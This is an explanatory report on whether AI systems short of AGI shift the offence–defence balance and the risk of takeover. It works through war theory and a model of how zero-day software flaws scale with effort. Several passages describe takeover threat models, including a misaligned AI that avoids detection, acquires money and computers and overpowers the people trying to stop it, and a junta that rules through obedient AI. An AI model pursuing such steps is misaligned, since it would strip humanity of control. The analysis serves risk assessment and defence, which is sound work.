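# Whether narrow AI before AGI changes the offence–defence balance and the risk of takeover

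## What narrow AI, AGI and takeover mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that beat people at some tasks and fail at others have existed for decades. Some now find flaws in software, design proteins and prove theorems. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI could do large-scale harm and how to prevent it, have mostly worried about a more powerful machine that can do nearly everything a skilled person can. The systems that come before such a machine may help attackers more than defenders, or the reverse. They may also raise or lower the chance that an AI, or a few people with one, ends up in control of everybody else.

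A narrow AI is a system that is highly capable in one field or task and of little use outside it, such as Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built an undisputed AGI, but an example would be a program that a firm could put into any desk job, from tax law to running a research group, and that would do the job as well as a good professional. Intermediate AI is a wider class than narrow AI and covers any system, specialised or general-purpose, that is stronger than ordinary software but falls short of AGI. It includes Stockfish and the early language models behind chatbots.

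Takeover means that an AI system, or a small group of people using AI, seizes lasting control over society against everyone else's will. This has not happened. A junta, for instance, might take over by replacing its soldiers and civil servants with obedient AI systems, so that it no longer needed other people's cooperation to stay in power.

### Three senses of "narrow"

The oldest sense of "narrow" concerns what a system can do. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) offers a practical test: a system is narrow if, after a small change in the context or task, someone has to reprogram it before it performs well again.

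In everyday speech, "narrow" also describes how people use a system. A bank that licenses a general language model and uses it only to sort complaints might well say that it runs a narrow AI, even though the model can also write code and plan a holiday.

Other systems are general but fall below human level in some abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) described that year's models as "narrower than well-educated humans overall but far smarter on some specific tasks". Researchers usually call such a profile "jagged".

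A chess engine is narrow in both ability and use. If the rules changed how the knight moves, programmers would have to modify the engine. It is not jagged, because it has no general abilities that could be uneven.

Protein models are harder to classify. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and biologists use related models to design new proteins. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists AlphaFold as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from more than 30 countries and international bodies, counts AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because biologists can adapt models of this type to many jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped peptides. Both classifications are defensible.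 Such models have many uses within molecular biology but none outside it, which makes them narrow by the definition above. A law that exempted "narrow AI" would need to specify whether the exemption covered them.

Unlike the chess engine, a general model set to find software flaws is narrow only in use. Its abilities are broad and uneven, and it is kept on its task by an instruction and any restrictions its operator has imposed.

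| System | Narrow in what it can do | Narrow in what people use it for | General but uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protein-design model | Yes, though broad within biology | Mostly | No |
| General model set to find software flaws | No | Yes | Yes |

The only safety limit that is hard to remove is a limit on what a system is able to do. Aguirre explains this in terms of prediction. People can't foresee a top chess program's next move, but they know it will play chess. A general-purpose system may surprise them in which fields it works in, what it does there and what results. A stolen chess engine can only play chess, but someone who stole the flaw-finding model could also use it to program, translate and plan.

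### How general models overtook the specialists

Many older discussions assumed that powerful systems before AGI would be specialists. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger based their timeline on forecasts from 2017. It runs from game-playing programs and self-driving cars, through drones and household robots, to a human-level system that improves itself. In the narrow stage, they expected programs with superhuman skill in a few areas, such as searching for computer vulnerabilities and writing phishing emails. They imagined computer viruses that had these skills but could not improve themselves.

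They were right about the tasks but not about the kind of machine that would do them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that developers long made progress by specialising, as with Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then moved clearly towards general-purpose systems. Language was the turning point. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and because texts cover every subject, doing this well takes some grasp of all those subjects. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, regards language as a task that opens the way to all the others.

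Some older reasoning about narrow AI applies less well to general models. Turchin and Denkenberger could assume that a narrow system depends on people for everything outside its specialty, including self-improvement. A general model that writes software and carries out research depends on people for less, even if it is still worse than they are at some things.

In December 2026 the strongest AI systems solve research-level mathematics, write software, operate computers and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. They are at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a collection of very difficult mathematics problems), 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Tests differ in difficulty, so the gaps between these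 scores are only a rough guide to where the model is weak. Performance also depends on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one step to the next. Unreleased models can be stronger still. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company says a stronger internal model generated the proof and Astra then formalised and checked it.

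### Where AGI begins

Some people would call a system with those results AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to doing so at the launch. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and declined to make a formal declaration, but closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said flatly that AGI had arrived. AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

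The term "AGI" has long been vague. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable almost anywhere that human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. The most useful later step was to separate how well a system performs from how many things it can do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) grades performance from 0 (no AI) to 5 ("superhuman"), with the median skilled adult at level 2 ("competent"), and grades narrow and general systems separately. On this scheme, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but weak. The division into narrow and general may itself be too simple. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026)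 reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel consider generality a matter of degree and divide it into five levels.

Definitions also differ over whom the machine has to match. Hendrycks and colleagues choose a well-educated adult and weight ten abilities equally, from mathematics to hearing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so a system can pass difficult exams and still lack an ability that people use in ordinary office work. Those models are now outdated, but their results still illustrate how requiring breadth lowers a score. Burnell and colleagues would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system at the level of top experts in essentially every cognitive task, a standard that no single human meets.

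The standard of "skilled people at nearly all cognitive work" falls between these. It suits this subject because a takeover depends heavily on how much the AI still needs people. An AI that cannot do some essential part of the work needs people to do it, and they can refuse, make mistakes or tell others. A system that matches an average adult on a battery of tests might still need many such people.

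The dispute over whether AGI has arrived is partly about evidence and partly about what the term means. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that it has arrived in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026). Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence, since a benchmark measures particular abilities under controlled conditions. Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

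Anyone who agrees with Huang will think that the intermediate period, when intermediate AI has large effects but AGI has not yet arrived, is already over. Under the definition used here, it is probably still under way, because the published results, though extraordinary in places, do not establish skilled performance across nearly all cognitive work. The label matters less than it seems, because calling a system AGI does not change whether it can break into a power grid or function without its operators.

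### Takeover by an AI and takeover by people

Either a machine or a person can end up in charge, and the two cases need different explanations.

To seize control, a machine would normally have to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Developers may train a system on a goal that only approximates what they want, or the system may learn a goal that fits its training but produces unintended behaviour in new situations. Turchin and Denkenberger mention an exaggerated example of the first, in which a machine told to maximise happiness tiles the universe with smiley faces. People already switch off software that does things nobody intended, so to take over, a misaligned system would also need to be able to overcome them and keep them from regaining control.

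When people use AI to take over, the AI may work exactly as they wish. A perfectly obedient system is ideal for a would-be dictator, so research that makes AI follow its user's instructions does not reduce this danger and could increase it. Aguirre describes an intermediate option, an AI that mostly obeys its user but refuses to break the law or harm others. This helps only as long as the people attempting the takeover cannot retrain it.

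Turchin and Denkenberger sort AI catastrophes by the power of the system and by whose agency causes them, because the cause shows where to aim prevention. For AI at about human level or beyond, their table includes an AI that kills people to dominate the world and, under AI aligned with malevolent humans, a doomsday weapon for global blackmail. For narrow AI, the table lists no catastrophes caused by non-aligned systems, only ones caused by people or society at large: an accident in critical infrastructure, terrorists using AI in biotechnology, or an owner who gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose their will on everyone else. The table lists conceivable cases without giving probabilities. It also assumes that narrow systems depend on people, which is less true of a jagged general model that acts on its own for hours.

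Some bad outcomes fall outside both cases. Bengio and colleagues use "passive loss of control" for a society that hands so many decisions to AI that humans gradually lose control. Nobody seizes control, and perhaps nobody objects until late. This is a serious worry, but it counts as takeover only if someone or something then keeps control from people who want it back.

### Three ways in which systems before AGI could matter

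A little arithmetic keeps the possible effects apart. Let *e* be the chance of a takeover before AGI arrives. Let *m* be the chance that, if none has happened by then, a misaligned AGI or people using AGI will attempt one. Let *s* be the chance that such an attempt succeeds. Then

P(takeover) = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *m* × *s*.

Intermediate AI could be enough for a takeover by itself, which is a claim about *e*. Superhuman skill alone is not enough. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess in under a day by playing against itself. The paper estimates that it could win a hundred games against all the world's grandmasters together before losing one. This skill gave it no power outside the game. It is unclear whether superhuman skill in a more dangerous field, such as hacking or weapons, would be enough, and whether a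 person could supply what the AI lacks.

Intermediate AI could also change *s* by changing how well defended the world is when AGI arrives. If defenders use it to repair software and prepare for engineered diseases, the world will be harder for a later AGI to take over. If attackers gain more from it, AGI may arrive in a world of compromised computers and weakened governments. The outcome depends partly on the offence–defence balance, which is roughly how much an attacker must spend relative to a defender to reach a given goal. Turchin and Denkenberger also list the absence of AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, because other dangers would then go unchecked.

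The remaining route changes *m* by affecting how AGI itself is developed. Intermediate systems can help researchers test and align later systems, but they can also help build those systems faster, leaving less time for testing. Aguirre expects AI tools to help people govern powerful AI, but also warns that a runaway is likely once AI matches human researchers at AI research. A government that fears a rival's next model also has a reason to hurry its own.

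Suppose, with invented numbers, that *e* is 1%, *m* is 20% and *s* is 50%. The total is then about 11%. Better defences that halve *s* reduce it to about 6%, but if the same tools also set off a race that doubles *m*, the total returns to about 11%. A single system that finds software flaws could plausibly help a small group of attackers this year, let defenders fix much of the world's code over the next few years, and meanwhile write the code for its own successor.

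## What the offence–defence balance measures

Political scientists developed the idea of an offence–defence balance to explain wars between states. It originally compared the cost of conquering territory with the cost of holding it. Writers on AI and biotechnology later borrowed it for questions such as whether a tool that finds software flaws helps attackers more than defenders. People who apply it to hacking or engineered diseases mean something similar, but they often don't say which attack they have in mind or who is defending.

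### From a dollar of defence to a ratio

The modern debate goes back to Robert Jervis's 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma". In a security dilemma, states that want only to be left alone still end up arming against each other, because when one arms to protect itself, its neighbours become less safe and arm in turn. Jervis argued that the dilemma is far less dangerous when defending is easier than attacking. To find out which is easier, he asked whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If fifty cents is enough, two countries with equal budgets can both be safe, but if it takes two dollars, neither can count on holding out against the other, even if both are peaceful.

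In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones defended a narrow version of the offence–defence balance against its critics. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) again defines the balance as the amount a state must invest in offence to offset an adversary's investment in defence. In this version, technology alone sets the balance. The balance has a single value for the whole world at any given time because new weapons spread quickly. Cannon, for example, made it cheaper to attack a castle. Suppose a lord had spent 100 gold coins on walls, and a besieger had to spend 300 coins to get past them before cannon and 80 afterwards. The balance would have moved from 3:1 to 4:5.

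*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) made the ratio explicit by dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the defender's forces. If the defender's forces cost $10 billion and the attacker needs forces costing $15 billion, the balance is 1.5:1. A ratio above one favours the defender, and a ratio below one favours the attacker. Glaser and Kaufmann assume that both sides choose their forces and strategies as well as they can, so the ratio doesn't reflect either side's incompetence. They also leave out how rich each side is, so the balance alone doesn't predict who will win. At a balance of 3:1, for example, a country that can spend five times as much as its neighbour can still conquer it.

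In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) offers two ways to measure the balance. One is the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a country with comparable resources. The other is the resource advantage the aggressor needs for a given chance of success. His term "offense dominant" can mislead. Since conquering is almost never easier than defending, he applies the term to periods when conquest is merely easier than usual. It doesn't imply that an aggressor could succeed with fewer resources than the defender.

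### Why a balance needs a goal and two sides

As Lynn-Jones describes it, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance between two particular states in a particular military scenario, rather than for the whole world, because geography, nationalism and the attacker's territorial goals affect the costs just as weapons do. Every pair of states has two balances, one for each direction of attack.

The Course Correct, an online publication, illustrates the offence–defence balance with three invented countries in its 2026 essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*. Countryland wants to seize half of Nationplace, which is mountainous. Attacking costs three times as much as defending, so the balance is 3:1. If Countryland wanted all of Nationplace, the defenders would have to spread a small population over the whole territory, and the ratio might fall to 1:1. Stateground has long, exposed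 coasts, so invading it might cost half as much as defending it, a ratio of 1:2. Countryland could have the same technology in all three cases.

Whether a weapon favours offence or defence depends on the attacker's goal. Lynn-Jones notes that most supporters of offence–defence theory think nuclear weapons enormously strengthened defence against conquest, because a state that conquers a nuclear-armed country is likely to be destroyed itself. But nuclear weapons help an attacker whose goal is to destroy a city. Similarly, an engineered virus might make it easy to kill people but do little to help an attacker rule them, so a balance measured for mass killing is weak evidence about takeover.

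Jervis treated the advantage of striking first separately from the question of cost. He asked whether a state with a given stock of weapons does better to attack or to wait. If two countries park all their bombers in the open, each could destroy the other's air force by attacking first, even if mountains make it far too expensive for either to occupy the other. Jervis expected the cost ratio to matter most for arms races, and the advantage of moving first to matter most in a crisis, when neither side dares to wait. Glaser and Kaufmann leave first-move advantages out of their ratio.

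Easier conquest makes a surprise attack more valuable, even when the surprise itself works no better than before. Van Evera imagines a surprise attack that reverses the ratio of forces between two states from 2:1 to 1:2. If an attacker needs a 3:1 advantage to conquer, neither state can conquer the other before or after the strike. If an attacker needs only 1.5:1, the strike allows a state that could have been conquered to conquer the other instead.

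### Levy's objection

The political scientist Jack Levy objected in 1984 that the notion was too vague and broad to explain anything. Earlier writers had used it for the ease of conquest, the character of weapons, the spending that each side needs and the incentive to strike first, as if these were one thing, but the example of the parked bombers shows that they are not. Sorting weapons into offensive and defensive ones doesn't help much either, because a weapon such as the tank can lead an invasion or repel one. The World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried to limit "offensive" weapons and failed. Lynn-Jones gives bridging equipment as one of the few clear cases, since armies mainly use it to cross rivers in enemy territory.

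Later versions had a similar problem. Van Evera counts military technology, doctrine, geography, the popularity of governments and the behaviour of allies as parts of a single balance. This lets him explain many wars, but other scholars might weigh the same factors differently. Richard Betts called this combined balance a "gross megavariable". Critics also complained that if the balance includes everything that makes conquest feasible, the claim that wars are more likely when it favours offence is close to a truism. Van Evera challenged them to find errors in his historical assessments.

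A more modest notion of the balance avoids the objection. Lynn-Jones describes how the US Army could measure it at its training centre in California. The commander of a defending force would get a fixed sum to buy any conventional weapons and troops at current prices. An attacking commander would get a larger sum in each repeated exercise until the attackers won, say, 70% of the time. The balance for that year would be the sum the attackers needed relative to the defenders' budget. Lynn-Jones compares this measure to an inflation index, which is based on a somewhat arbitrary basket of goods but shows an informative trend as long as the basket stays the same.

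A number of this kind would describe one sort of battle but would not explain the politics of an era. During the Cold War, nuclear weapons made conquest between the superpowers about as difficult as it has ever been. As the theory predicts, the superpowers never fought each other directly, but they ran a vigorous arms race that should have been unnecessary, and smaller wars were frequent. Lynn-Jones suggests that the balance may matter only when it is extreme, and he advises scholars to stop trying to define "the" balance. This advice suits AI, because "AI favours offence" is too vague to test. A testable claim would specify a goal, an attacker and a defender, for example that a hospital must now spend twice as much as a ransomware gang to keep the gang out.

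### When either side can attack

A lone terrorist with a virus is always the attacker, and the public is always the defender. Rival governments can each do both. The Course Correct proposes that in such cases one should multiply the two balances. It keeps the 3:1 for an attack by Countryland on Nationplace, and adds that Countryland is badly exposed while Nationplace has built its forces for attack. If Nationplace attacks, the balance is 1:6. The compound balance is then

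3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2.

The product makes sense in light of each country's choices. Suppose each faces a rival that spends $1 billion on either attack or defence. Countryland needs $3 billion to overcome the rival's defences, but $6 billion to stop its attack. Nationplace needs about $167 million to overcome the defences and about $333 million to stop the attack. Both get twice as much from a dollar spent on attack as from one spent on defence, even though Countryland is at a disadvantage in attack and Nationplace could defend itself cheaply.

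The figure measures how tempting it is to attack, assuming that the rival spends the same sum either way. It doesn't predict who will attack or show whether either country wants anything the other has. It does correct the common mistake of looking only at one country's borders. A government that does this may conclude that defence has the advantage even when the balance across both countries favours war.

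Countryland now builds huge walls along both its borders. The balance for an attack by Nationplace rises from 1:6 to 1:1, and the compound balance between the two countries improves from 1:2 to 3:1. But Stateground has a secret stock of biological weapons, which it never dared to use because the disease might spread back across the border, and the walls remove that fear. If the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground drops to 1:50, the geometric mean of the two pairs is √(3 × 0.02), or about 1:4, so the walls have made the whole system more dangerous even though the border with Nationplace is safer.

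The story is contrived, and The Course Correct concedes that the trouble disappears if people still cross the walls in large numbers, or if Countryland allies with Stateground. It also leaves open how to combine the pairs, since an average is only one option. But real defences can have this effect. A country with a good missile shield has less reason to fear retaliation, so a shield can make a first strike more attractive. The essay criticises a simple form of defensive acceleration, the policy of speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangers they counter. It accepts that the policy is promising in some cases, such as vaccines against a terrorist's virus, where the defence doesn't tempt anyone to attack.

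A shift towards defence can leave two rival states worse off, according to a model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2021). In the model, two states choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. If defence has a large advantage, a few weapons are enough to deter an attack, and this is the best case for both states. If offence has a large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be small and short and to do little damage. The worst case lies in between, so the states' welfare forms a U when plotted against offensive advantage. In this middle range, states must arm heavily to deter each other, and the wars that still happen are larger, longer and more destructive.

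If this is right, improving defences from a very poor level could make things worse before it makes them better. The result is weaker for takeover, because the model is about states that can expect to go on living with each other. A short war does less damage, but its loser may lose everything, and a quick victory is the outcome to fear when the winner would gain lasting control over society.

Scholars also disagree about how leaders behave when conquest is easy. James Fearon argued that they should become more careful, because they could lose their whole country in a war. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds that very few policymakers have ever treated the strength of offence as a reason for caution. He thinks leaders' beliefs about the balance have affected the risk of war even more than the balance itself. Before 1914, many European leaders believed that attackers had the advantage, and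 they acted on that belief before trench warfare proved it wrong.

### Whether the balance ever changes much

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), Maxwell Tabarrok argued that history gives little support to fears of a sudden offensive breakthrough. If new technology regularly favoured attackers, the share of people who die in conflicts should have risen as weapons improved. A graph of death rates over the past several centuries shows large swings but no clear long-run trend, although gunpowder, aircraft and nuclear weapons all arrived in that time. Tabarrok's explanation is that rivals soon copy a new weapon, which gives its inventor a strong reason to find a defence against it. He used this argument to question whether an AI could defeat humanity by inventing weapons.

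The mechanism is plausible, but the graph shows deaths in conflict, which *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out are not a measure of the balance. Easy conquest may cause more wars, while strong defence may make each war longer, as in the trenches of the First World War, so a shift in either direction could raise or lower deaths. Changes in territory would be a better sign, and these look less stable. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups a hundred thousand years ago surely controlled far less than 1%. Territory is an imperfect measure too, since roads, writing and tax offices also help states grow.

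An offence–defence balance that is stable on average would not be very reassuring, because a takeover needs only one short period of superiority, provided the winner can make the result last. States have often conquered or wiped out others during such periods, and it did not help the victims that the victors later had to defend themselves. A temporary advantage may even encourage a state to attack before its rivals catch up.

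Tabarrok's mechanism is weaker still against a misaligned AI. People can copy one another's weapons and are vulnerable to the same ones. But if an AI that no longer needed human workers poisoned the air, it would threaten everyone and do little harm to itself. It would have no reason to invent a cure, and people could not use the same weapon against it. Most systems before AGI depend on people to run power stations and replace broken machines, so Tabarrok's reasoning works better for them than for a fully independent AGI.

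The record of the worst wars is harder to interpret. Before 1600, no conflict on the graph killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several in each century since have done so. This could mean that weapons have become more destructive. A commenter suggested instead that wars now involve more of the planet at once. The English Civil War killed around 4.5% of the country's population but barely affected the world death rate, while the world wars drew in much of the globe. Either way, the peaks in the death rate have risen even though the average has no clear trend, and people who worry about takeover care mostly about the peaks.

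### How separate fields combine

Even a good measurement covers only one field, such as computer security, biology or drone warfare. Barten and Martin argued in July 2025 that losing a single field is enough if that field suffices for takeover. Strong protection against disease doesn't help a society whose enemy can seize control by hacking. An average across fields can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose the balance favours defence by 10:1 in nine fields and offence by 50:1 in a tenth. The geometric mean is about 5:1 in favour of defence, but an attacker who is free to choose a field will choose the tenth.

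The claim depends on whether success in one field is enough for takeover, and most of the disagreement is about that condition. If it is enough, an attacker has several separate routes to takeover. Otherwise, the attacker has to succeed at several things in turn, which gives a very different estimate of the risk.

An attacker's chance of success depends partly on whether they need just one of several routes to be open or every step of a plan to work. If defenders block each of five independent routes with 90% probability, the chance that all five are blocked is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one is open. If a plan has five steps, each 50% likely to work once the earlier ones have, the chance that the whole plan works is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

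The best place to spend money on defence also depends on whether attackers have several separate routes or must complete a sequence of steps. With separate routes, the weakest defence matters most. If defenders block four routes with 99% probability and the fifth with only 60%, the chance that at least one route is open is 42%, no better than with five defences at 90%. With a sequence of steps, defenders can concentrate on whichever step is easiest to obstruct. Cutting the chance that one step succeeds from 50% to 5% reduces the whole plan's chance from 3% to 0.3%.

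Both results depend heavily on independence. Defences may fail for a common reason, for instance because every field relies on the same vulnerable software. Likewise, an AI that is clever enough to complete one step is probably clever enough for the next. In the extreme case, where everything succeeds or fails together, the order of the two results reverses:

| | Independent | All succeed or fail together |
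|---|---|---|
| At least one of five routes is open (each blocked with 90% probability) | 41% | 10% |
| A plan of five steps succeeds (each with 50% probability) | 3% | 50% |

Being able to try every step twice also improves the attacker's odds. If the second try is as likely to work as the first, each step works 75% of the time and the whole plan 24% of the time. Software can often retry easily, but a failed coup usually alerts the people who can prevent another.

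The picture of separate routes fits attacks in which one success is enough. A thief needs only one unpatched computer to get into a company's network, and a terrorist who wants to cause a pandemic needs only one pathogen that works. The picture would also fit a takeover if controlling one field gave control of the rest, for example if breaking into military computers let an attacker command the weapons and keep everyone else locked out.

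Most routes to takeover look more like a sequence of steps, because the attacker has to keep control as well as gain it. A misaligned AI that still needs people would have to avoid detection, obtain money and computers, overcome the people who try to stop it, and then get others to work for it indefinitely. Stolen passwords or a deadly virus would help with only some of these steps. People who use AI to take over may have far fewer steps to complete. If a head of government who already commands the army and the police has completed three of the five steps, the chance of completing the other two is 25%.

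## How more capable tools on both sides shift the balance

A better tool for finding software flaws helps attackers break into computers and helps defenders repair their programs. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that these effects usually don't cancel out. In their models, when both sides invest more, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. If AI follows this pattern, better tools will eventually make software safer, but some dangerous years may come first.

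### The contest success function

Lynn-Jones expressed the offence–defence balance as a single ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat $1 million of defence, the ratio implies that $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that doubling both budgets can change the outcome. Suppose a country can afford a wall along only half its border. An invading army will go round it, so the wall achieves little. With twice the money, the country could wall off the whole border, which is far more than twice as useful. In 1940, the German army avoided France's Maginot Line, fortifications that covered only part of the country's eastern border, partly because of the cost.

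To allow for such cases, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, which is a rule that gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments:

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*).

Here *A* is what the attacker invests, *D* is what the defender invests, and *S* is how well the attack goes. *S* could be the area of land captured, the number of flaws found, or 1 for a victory and 0 for a defeat. Luck affects most attacks, so the formula uses E[*S*], the average of *S* over many attempts.

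Investment can be measured in dollars or in capabilities, such as the number of flaws a team can find in a month. Capabilities are the more useful unit for AI. If a new model lets every security researcher find twice as many flaws, investment in this sense has doubled on both sides, even though nobody has spent more. One can find out how the balance scales by increasing *A* and *D* in the same proportion and checking whether E[*S*] rises or falls.

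### A program with ten flaws

The software model counts zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four zero-days in Windows. In the model, a program has *N* flaws. Attackers and defenders search it separately and at random, and each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. Defenders fix everything they find.

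The attacker finds min(*N*, *A*) flaws, meaning *A* flaws or all *N* of them, whichever is smaller. The defenders miss *N* − min(*N*, *D*) flaws, and dividing by *N* gives the share they miss. Because the two searches are independent, this share is also the chance that the defenders have missed any particular flaw the attacker finds. The expected number of zero-days is therefore

E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

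If a program has ten flaws and both sides put in an effort of 2, the attacker finds two flaws and the defenders miss 80% of the ten, so the attacker can expect 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 zero-days. The expected number peaks at 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 when both efforts are 5. It falls to 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 at an effort of 8, and to zero at 10, because the defenders have then found every flaw.

Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute the early rise to what they call "gap exploitation". When each side has found only a few flaws, they have rarely found the same ones, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. The later fall comes from "defensive saturation", when defenders have covered so many possible points of attack that few gaps remain. In 2005 Eric Rescorla argued that finding flaws does little to protect anyone, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. In the model, his argument holds when effort is low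 but not when it is high.

The ratio of attacker effort to defender effort, which Lynn-Jones treated as fixed, also changes. When defenders put in 2 units of effort, an attacker needs 1.25 to expect one zero-day. When defenders put in 5, the attacker needs 2, and when they put in 8, the attacker needs 5. The ratio therefore falls from about 0.6:1 to 0.4:1, then returns to about 0.6:1. If defenders put in 9, the attacker has to find all ten flaws to expect one that works.

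The averages understate the risk from an attacker who needs only one way in. If each side finds exactly as many flaws as its effort allows, the chance that the attacker has at least one zero-day is 98% at an effort of 2 and over 99% at 5. It is still 98% at 8, even though the average number of zero-days has fallen back to 1.6. The chance then falls to 90% at 9 and zero at 10, so the shift to defence against such an attacker comes late and suddenly.

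Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. For example, a front might have ten places where an attacker could break through. At most one unit of troops can fight effectively at each place, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength to win. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has 2 units, the attacker sends one to each of two places, where it meets only 0.2 units of defenders. Those defenders stop 0.4 units of attackers, so 0.6 get through at each place, or 1.2 in total. If each side has 5 units, the defender has 0.5 units at each place, which is enough to stop a full unit of attackers, so none get through.

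The Normandy landings of 1944 depended on a gap in the German defences. The Allies deceived the Germans about where they would land, so the German army had to guard many beaches. It could have defended every plausible beach more easily if both sides had had far more troops, but if both had had far fewer, the Allies might have landed too small a force to achieve anything.

### Overlapping searches and new code

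The software model assumes that each side finds flaws independently of the other, but any overlap in what they find helps the defender. If both sides found flaws in the same order and put in equal effort, the attacker would never have a zero-day. If there were a 50% chance of this and the searches were otherwise random, the peak would fall from 2.5 zero-days to 1.25.

AI could increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find, because two sides running the same model on the same code will probably notice many of the same mistakes. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might have this effect and might even offset the attacker's early gain, but they had no data on such tools. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart's 2017 analysis for the RAND Corporation suggested that researchers seldom rediscover flaws that others have found, but it was inconclusive and predates today's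 models.

The model also favours the defender unrealistically by assuming that nobody adds new flaws. Suppose defenders have fixed eight flaws out of ten when an update introduces five more. The program now has seven unfixed flaws. An attacker who makes an effort of 8 before the defenders search again can expect 8 × 7/15, or about 3.7 zero-days, instead of 1.6. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out that new features, suppliers' code changes and even security fixes can all introduce flaws. It also cites Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complicated ones.

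Saturation is therefore possible only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers create them. Defenders have the advantage of being able to search new code before releasing it. A company that runs the best available model on every update could keep its software close to saturation even as the code changes.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that each unit of effort yields as many flaws as the last. In reality, the easy flaws are found first. They report that allowing for this doesn't change the basic pattern.

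### Fixes that users don't install

In the model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defenders find it. In practice, the developer has to write a fix, and then the owners of the affected computers have to install it, which many do late or never. The following extension is this report's own, not Garfinkel and Dafoe's.

Suppose that only a share *p* of installations receive each fix. If the attacker finds a flaw, the chance that the defenders have found it too is *D*/*N*, and the chance that a given installation is protected against it is *pD*/*N*. Call the average number of flaws that an attacker can use against an installation its exposure. As long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*,

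exposure = *A* × (1 − *pD*/*N*).

With ten flaws and equal effort, the results are:

| Effort on each side | Exposure if all install fixes | Exposure if 80% do | Exposure if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

With equal effort on both sides, exposure peaks at an effort of *N*/(2*p*), where *p* is the share of installations that receive fixes. This peak comes before saturation only if *p* is more than a half. If half the installations receive fixes, exposure rises until saturation and then stays level, so the balance never swings back to defence. If 80% receive them, the balance does swing back, but even perfect tools leave the average installation with two usable flaws.

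These averages combine very different computers. At saturation with *p* = 0.5, half of the installations have no usable flaws and the other half have all ten. An attacker who is willing to extort money from anyone can target the second half. An attacker who wants to take over a country may have to break into particular military or government networks, so the relevant *p* is the share of those networks that receive fixes.

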